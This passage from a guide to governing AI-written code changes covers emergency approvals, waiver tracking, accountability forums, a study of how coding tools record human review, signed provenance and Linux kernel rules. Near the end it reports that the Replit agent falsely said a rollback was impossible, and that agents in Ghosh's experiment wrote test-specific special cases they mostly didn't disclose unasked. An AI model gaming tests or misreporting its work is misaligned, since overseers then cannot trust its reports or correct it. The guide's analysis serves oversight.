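**Under the first rule**, only the head of security may accept a login change that fails a security test, and nobody can stand in for her. The engineer keeps calling her, and the fix remains unreleased. At 06:30 she wakes up and sees that the table has grown because somebody is guessing customers' passwords by the thousand. The fix would remove the limit on guesses, so she refuses it. The agent writes another version that keeps the limit and clears old entries from the table, and logins recover at 07:15. By then, 2,100 logins have failed since 02:00.

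If the shop considers one break-in as bad as 100 failed logins, releasing the first fix would have been better than waiting only if the attacker had got into fewer than 21 accounts. The engineer had no way to estimate that number at 2 a.m.

Under the second rule, if the head of security doesn't answer within ten minutes, the deputy may decide. The head of security has also authorised the agent to block any network address that sends more than 20 login attempts a minute, for up to two hours. A block may shut out some genuine customers, such as students who share an address in a hall of residence, but the engineer can lift it at any time.

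The agent starts the block at 02:02, and failures fall to 100 an hour. The request reaches the deputy at 02:10. She calls back at 02:14, reads the half-page summary and refuses the fix, because the failed test has found a real problem. By 02:50 the agent has the version that clears the table ready, and it passes every test. The engineer reviews it, the deputy accepts the risk, and after a short canary release all customers have it by 03:15. Login changes normally need two reviewers, so a second reviewer reads it before noon.

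About 135 logins fail under this rule. Having a deputy accounts for most of the improvement, since about 500 would have failed without the block. If silence had counted as approval after ten minutes, the first fix would have gone live at 02:10, and the attacker could have made unlimited guesses whenever the table was slow.

If the deputy hadn't answered either, the request would have gone at 02:20 to the executive on call. If nobody had answered, the fix would have stayed unreleased. The engineer could have renewed the block once and then, if the attack continued, closed the login page until morning. The shop would have lost some sales, a possibility the head of security had to accept when she signed the rule.

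### When waivers pile up

Suppose developers ask for 12 waivers of the contrast test in a month, and the head of product grants 11. Either the test is faulty or she has stopped reading the requests. A colleague can find out which by looking at the 12 pages. If customers can read the text on nearly all of them, somebody should fix the test.

If nobody complained about the 11 waived pages, that would be weak evidence that such pages are sound, because at 95 percent confidence the result is compatible with a problem on almost one page in four.

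The shop should count the following every month:

| What to count | What a high number may mean |
|---|---|
| Waiver requests per 100 changes that a check examines | The check is faulty or too strict |
| Share of requests granted | The rule is wrong, or the risk owner approves without reading |
| Requests unanswered by the deadline | The risk owner needs more time or a deputy |
| Faults in waived changes, compared with changes that passed | The check was right |
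| Waivers still in use after their end date | Temporary exceptions have become permanent |
| Emergency sessions with no matching incident | Staff use emergency access for convenience |

AWS warns that people may use emergency access because changing a system directly is easier than going through the pipeline. Barrett and colleagues recommend attaching a ticket or case number to each sensitive action, so that a program can check whether the action matches a real case. They add that a team that repeatedly needs emergency access for the same task often needs a safer routine way to do it. If the shop's engineers open an emergency session every week to clear the same table, the shop should give them a tested command that does only that job.

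A low number of waivers isn't always a good sign, because developers who expect a refusal may split a change until it passes or weaken the check in another pull request. The shop should therefore compare the number of waivers with the number of edits to the checks, and ask developers which rules they find hardest to follow.

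## Explaining a release afterwards

Somebody may later ask why the shop released a change, whether it went through the normal process or as an exception. The shop should decide in advance who will answer, and keep the evidence that the answer depends on.

### Who owes an explanation, and to whom

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a person or an institution. The actor must explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

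This definition is narrower than everyday use. If the shop published all its release logs, it would be transparent, but Bovens would not call it accountable unless a particular forum could question it. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, or even rewards. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself; an ombudsman, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to act. An AI agent can't be the actor in this definition because it can't face consequences.

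Bovens wrote about European institutions, but his definition also works for a shop, which answers to several forums:

| Who asks | What they need to know | What may follow from a poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users, such as the support staff | What "expired" now means and what to tell customers | They work around the software |
| Customers | What happened to their order, why, and how the shop will put it right | A complaint, a claim or a lost customer |
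| Auditors | Whether the shop followed its own controls, with evidence | An adverse finding in the audit report |
| Regulators | Whether the shop met its legal duties and who was in charge | An order or a fine |
| Incident reviewers | What changed, what people knew at the time and which checks missed the fault | New rules, or a different risk owner |

One document can't serve all of them. A customer doesn't need the name of the model that wrote the code. Incident reviewers need details that are awkward for the people involved, such as how many other changes the approver had to read that day. People are more likely to volunteer these details if the reviewers have no say in discipline. This arrangement is still accountability under Bovens's definition, as long as somebody else can impose consequences.

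### Why the risk owner should give the explanation

The shop should make the risk owner responsible for explaining a release. She decided to expose customers to the risk, and that is the decision most forums want justified. She can also act on objections. If a customer complains that 30 minutes is too short for a bank transfer, she can reconsider the limit as head of Orders, while a developer could only pass the complaint on.

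The alternative is to give the duty to the engineer who instructed the agent. The engineer knows what they asked for, which versions they rejected and what surprised them, and having to explain the release may make them more careful. But the engineer can't explain why the company found the risk tolerable, and may be tempted to defend their request. An engineer who runs several agents may also remember little about any one change. The company could also unfairly blame the engineer for a decision that more senior people made.

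The engineer should therefore have the narrower duty of answering questions from the risk owner and incident reviewers about how the change came about. For a small internal tool, the engineer may also be the risk owner, and would then have both duties.

The "expired" status has two risk owners, the heads of Orders and Payments. Each explains their own part, but one should coordinate the replies so that customers don't hear conflicting explanations. The company is the one that acted in the eyes of customers and regulators, and it can't refer them to an employee.

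An agent can do most of the preparation. In a few minutes, it can collect the specification, test results, approvals and deployment times, and draft a reply that cites one of these records for every statement. The risk owner checks the draft and is accountable for it.

### What the tools record about a check

An agent can collect only what the tools have recorded. Farrag and Saber studied this by comparing coding tools' documentation, which describes what an agent can do, with the providers' terms, which assign responsibility for the result. On 16 August 2026 they archived 121 items, 107 distinct. The items covered four tools (GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), GitHub's controls, and 18 policy documents from seven providers.

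They followed a change through nine events: assigning the task, producing and approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running checks, review, approval, merge and deployment. They analysed these events along five dimensions:

- **Authority:** who may cause the event?
- **Execution:** who carried it out, and under which recorded identity?
- **Verification:** who has to check, and does anything force them to?
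- **Consequence:** do the terms make the provider or the user responsible for the output?
- **Record:** what shows afterwards that the event took place?

Frameworks for overseeing AI usually place verification on a single scale, from close human control to none. Farrag and Saber found that this scale mixes two questions: whether the product blocks progress until the check has happened, and whether a person performs the check.

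| | A person checks | A machine checks |
|---|---|---|
| **The product compels the check** | Required approvals on GitHub; Devin's prompt before a hosted deployment | Cursor's approving agent; required automatic tests |
| **The product doesn't compel it** | Advice to review a change before merging | Cursor's Bugbot, which reports bugs on every pull request |

Farrag and Saber tabulated 18 mechanisms, 15 of which compel a check. The vendors describe 13 of those 15 as something a customer can switch on, switch off or get permission to bypass. For nine of the 15, no vendor states the default setting, so Farrag and Saber had to infer it. A compelled check also may not involve any review. For example, a person must by default click a button before GitHub runs automatic workflows on Copilot's pull requests, but the button works whether or not the person has read the code.

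The gap between terms and product is clearest at Cursor. Its terms leave the evaluation to the user, but its approval product performs it. Farrag and Saber accept that a user can delegate the evaluation and remain responsible for it, so they don't call this a contradiction. They object that the approval looks the same whether a person or the agent formed the judgement, so nobody can check from the record whether the user did what the terms require. GitHub's audit log can mark an actor as an agent. But a Cursor automation may run under the account of the person who set it up, and no page Farrag and Saber collected establishes that the log would mark it as an agent in that case.

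They found that the terms assign responsibility for output in general, and that none of the 18 policy documents mentions any of the nine events in its software sense. The tools record that somebody approved or merged a change, but no page, for any of the 36 combinations of tool and event, describes a record showing that the user carried out the duty to verify.

GitHub's audit log has especially little detail. As documented, its entry for a submitted review doesn't include whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented, and the log keeps entries for 180 days. The pull request page shows who approved the change, though not what they looked at, and it normally lasts as long as the repository. For most teams, then, Farrag and Saber go too far when they conclude that after seven months nobody could establish from the published record who endorsed a change.

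This weakness predates agents. Farrag and Saber cite a study of three open-source projects by McIntosh and colleagues, which found more faults after release in components whose changes had received little review participation, including approvals without discussion. They also cite Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 pull requests by agents. Of the merged requests, 5.5 percent showed no visible interaction, and 33.1 percent of the rejected ones had no observable reason for rejection. Someone may still have read the code without leaving a visible record.

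### How far to trust these findings

Claims that something is missing from a large set of documents are easy to get wrong. Farrag and Saber originally made eight such claims, and readers who hadn't made them refuted five. For example, the first reading of Claude Code's documentation turned up nothing that holds back a merge, but a second author later found a page describing a mode that by default blocks merging a pull request no human has approved.

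The finding that nothing records the user's verification isn't among the eight, and it held up on further readings of the same pages. But it is the same kind of claim, and a single page could still disprove it. Farrag and Saber advise weighing it against the fact that only three of the eight held up.

The classification of mechanisms is better supported. An independent coder who had not seen the original labels agreed on 23 of 25 decisions, but that is a small number, and much of the rest had no second reading. The study covers four prominent tools on one date, and documentation changes quickly. Farrag and Saber used Anthropic's Claude to help write scripts and draft text, and Anthropic is one of the providers they assess.

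Most importantly, they studied documents rather than teams, so they could have missed good records that a company keeps but no vendor describes. They also found no dispute or investigation that failed because a record was missing. Their study gives the shop a reason to keep its own record, but doesn't estimate how often the shop will need it.

### What signed provenance proves

Part of that record is provenance, the history of how a piece of software came to exist, and it can be very hard to forge. Three widely used projects help to secure it. SLSA specifies levels of protection for software as it passes from source code to finished program. In-toto lets each step in the pipeline produce a signed statement of what it did. Sigstore makes it easier to sign software and check which identity signed it.

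According to Farrag and Saber, these tools establish that a step ran and that a named identity ran it. With them, the shop could prove that the program on its servers came from the version its reviewer approved and that nobody swapped it on the way, which would matter after a break-in.

The signatures don't establish that a person reviewed the change. The shop could add a signed statement that the reviewer's account approved it, but this would prove only that someone or something with access to the account gave the approval. A signed test report doesn't show that the test was right, either. If the agent wrongly assumed that the shop ignores late payments, the signed records would still contain that mistake.

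Signatures are also easy to misread. Cursor's cloud agents sign every commit, and GitHub displays a "verified" badge beside each one. The badge confirms that the commit came from Cursor, but a hurried reader could think it means someone checked the code.

### Who may sign for AI-assisted code in Linux

Each contribution to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, carries a "Signed-off-by" line. By adding it, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line, because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI generated, make sure it complies with the licence, and take full responsibility for it. An assistant that looks for bugs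 must state what it couldn't build or test, and must never send anything itself.

The Linux kernel documentation for version 7.0 also asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and the model version. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed writing only "LLM" instead, arguing that naming models gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information. He noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting the line from contributions.

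On 8 October the kernel's leading maintainers agreed to drop the requirement. Only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle carried the line, according to a count by the news site LWN cited in Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). One maintainer guessed that about 90 percent of contributors use language models. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others kept quiet for fear of a backlash. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman had defended the line as a signal to review AI-assisted code differently, but later supported removing it. The kernel's documentation no longer asks for the line.

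Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argues that contributors must understand their code, whatever tools they used. That is a good rule for deciding who is responsible, but the shop also has a practical reason to record which model version wrote each change. If one version turns out to mishandle refunds, the shop needs a list of everything that version wrote. The shop runs its own agents, so its pipeline can record the model automatically instead of relying on contributors' honesty, as the kernel did.

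### Why an agent's reasons are not proof

When someone asks an agent why it approved a change, the agent writes a new explanation from the question and whatever code and logs it can see, because there is no log of its reasons to consult. The notes that some models write before they act are better evidence, since they can't have been written in response to a later accusation, but they may leave out the factor that decided the outcome.

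Nobody can verify the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked, and it falsely reported that a rollback was impossible. In Ghosh's experiment, agents disclosed the special cases they had written for tests when he asked for a report, but two of the three models never did so unasked. Agents' reports can therefore be accurate and useful, but their content depends heavily on what someone asks. Neither case measures how often agents misstate their reasons.

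People's accounts of their own reasons are also unreliable. The developers in the eye-tracking study reviewed code differently from how they said they would. Still, a forum can later question a person, who has something to lose by misleading it.

The shop can test an agent's stated reason by changing the facts. Suppose the agent says it approved a new page colour because the contrast test had passed. An engineer could give it the same change 20 times with a failed contrast test. If the agent approves it 18 times, the test result probably didn't determine its original decision. If it refuses every time, the explanation is at least consistent with its behaviour. The engineer needs the same model version and instructions for this, so the shop has to record both.

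### A record for the "expired" status

The shop should write its record as people make the decisions, because an account written after a fault will reflect what everyone has learned since. Every entry below is invented.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Let support staff tell unpaid orders from cancelled ones. Unpaid orders expire after 30 minutes. After a late payment, reopen the order if the goods are available; otherwise refund in full. Never keep money without sending goods, and never sell one item twice. | Heads of Orders and Payments |
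| Author | The Orders coding agent, on instructions from a developer in Orders | Pipeline |
| Model | Exact model version, and the version of the agent's instructions | Pipeline |
| Checks | All 212 tests passed, nine of them on late payments. A checking agent found one fault, since repaired. Not tested: a payment that arrives in two parts. | Pipeline; the developer lists the gaps |
| Approver | A senior developer in Payments, 2 March, 11:20. "I followed a payment that arrives after the item is sold. I would have refused if the refund could fail silently." | Approver |
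| Delegation rule | None; a person must approve changes to orders and payments | Pipeline |
| Risk accepted, and by whom | Some customers who pay late will lose the item and wait three days for a refund. Staff will handle two-part payments by hand. Accepted for this version by the heads of Orders and Payments, 2 March. | Each risk owner |
| Release | 2 percent of users on 3 March, everyone on 4 March. A feature flag can turn the status off, but orders already marked keep the mark. | Pipeline |

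The field for untested cases is the one people will most want to leave empty. It is also the most useful after a fault, because it shows whether the risk owners knew a case was untested and accepted that, or whether nobody had thought of it.

If an agent approves a German translation of "expired" under a delegation rule, the approver field should name the agent and state that no person reviewed the change. A separate field should give the version of the rule and name the risk owner who signed it. Without this separation, a reader might assume that the risk owner had reviewed the translation.

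A program should store each record where neither agents nor developers can edit it, and add corrections as new entries. It must also keep the records for longer than the 180 days that GitHub keeps its audit log. If the written entries take three minutes per change, people will spend six hours a week writing them for the 120 changes they approve. The pipeline can fill in the records for the 180 delegated changes automatically.

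### Answering a customer and an auditor

A customer writes in April, "You took my money and sold my coat to someone else. Why?" The record explains the shop's policy, but not what happened to this order, so an agent also has to look up the order's history. It can then draft a reply for the support team:

"Your order expired at 14:30 because we hadn't received your payment. Another customer bought the last coat at 14:31, and your bank confirmed the payment at 14:32. We have refunded you in full. We put unpaid items back on sale after 30 minutes so that other customers can buy them."

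Before sending this, someone in support confirms that the refund went through. If it didn't, the software has violated its specification, and the shop should admit the fault and pay, without blaming the agent. If the customer replies that bank transfers often take longer than 30 minutes, support should forward the objection to the head of Orders. She can defend the limit or change it, but she should answer him.

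In October, an auditor asks who approved the change and whether the developer who requested it could have released it alone. The record names the approver, who works in another department and didn't instruct the agent. In addition to the record, the auditor will want to see the repository's settings from 2 March to confirm that they blocked a merge without her approval. Signed provenance can show that the shop deployed the version she approved. GitHub's audit log can no longer confirm the review because its entry expired at the end of August.

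The auditor may also ask how the shop knows that she read the code. The shop can offer her written sentence and the results of its tests with planted faults. But an agent could have written the sentence, and the test results cover the reviewers as a group. The head of Payments should admit that the shop can prove she approved the change, but not how carefully she read it.
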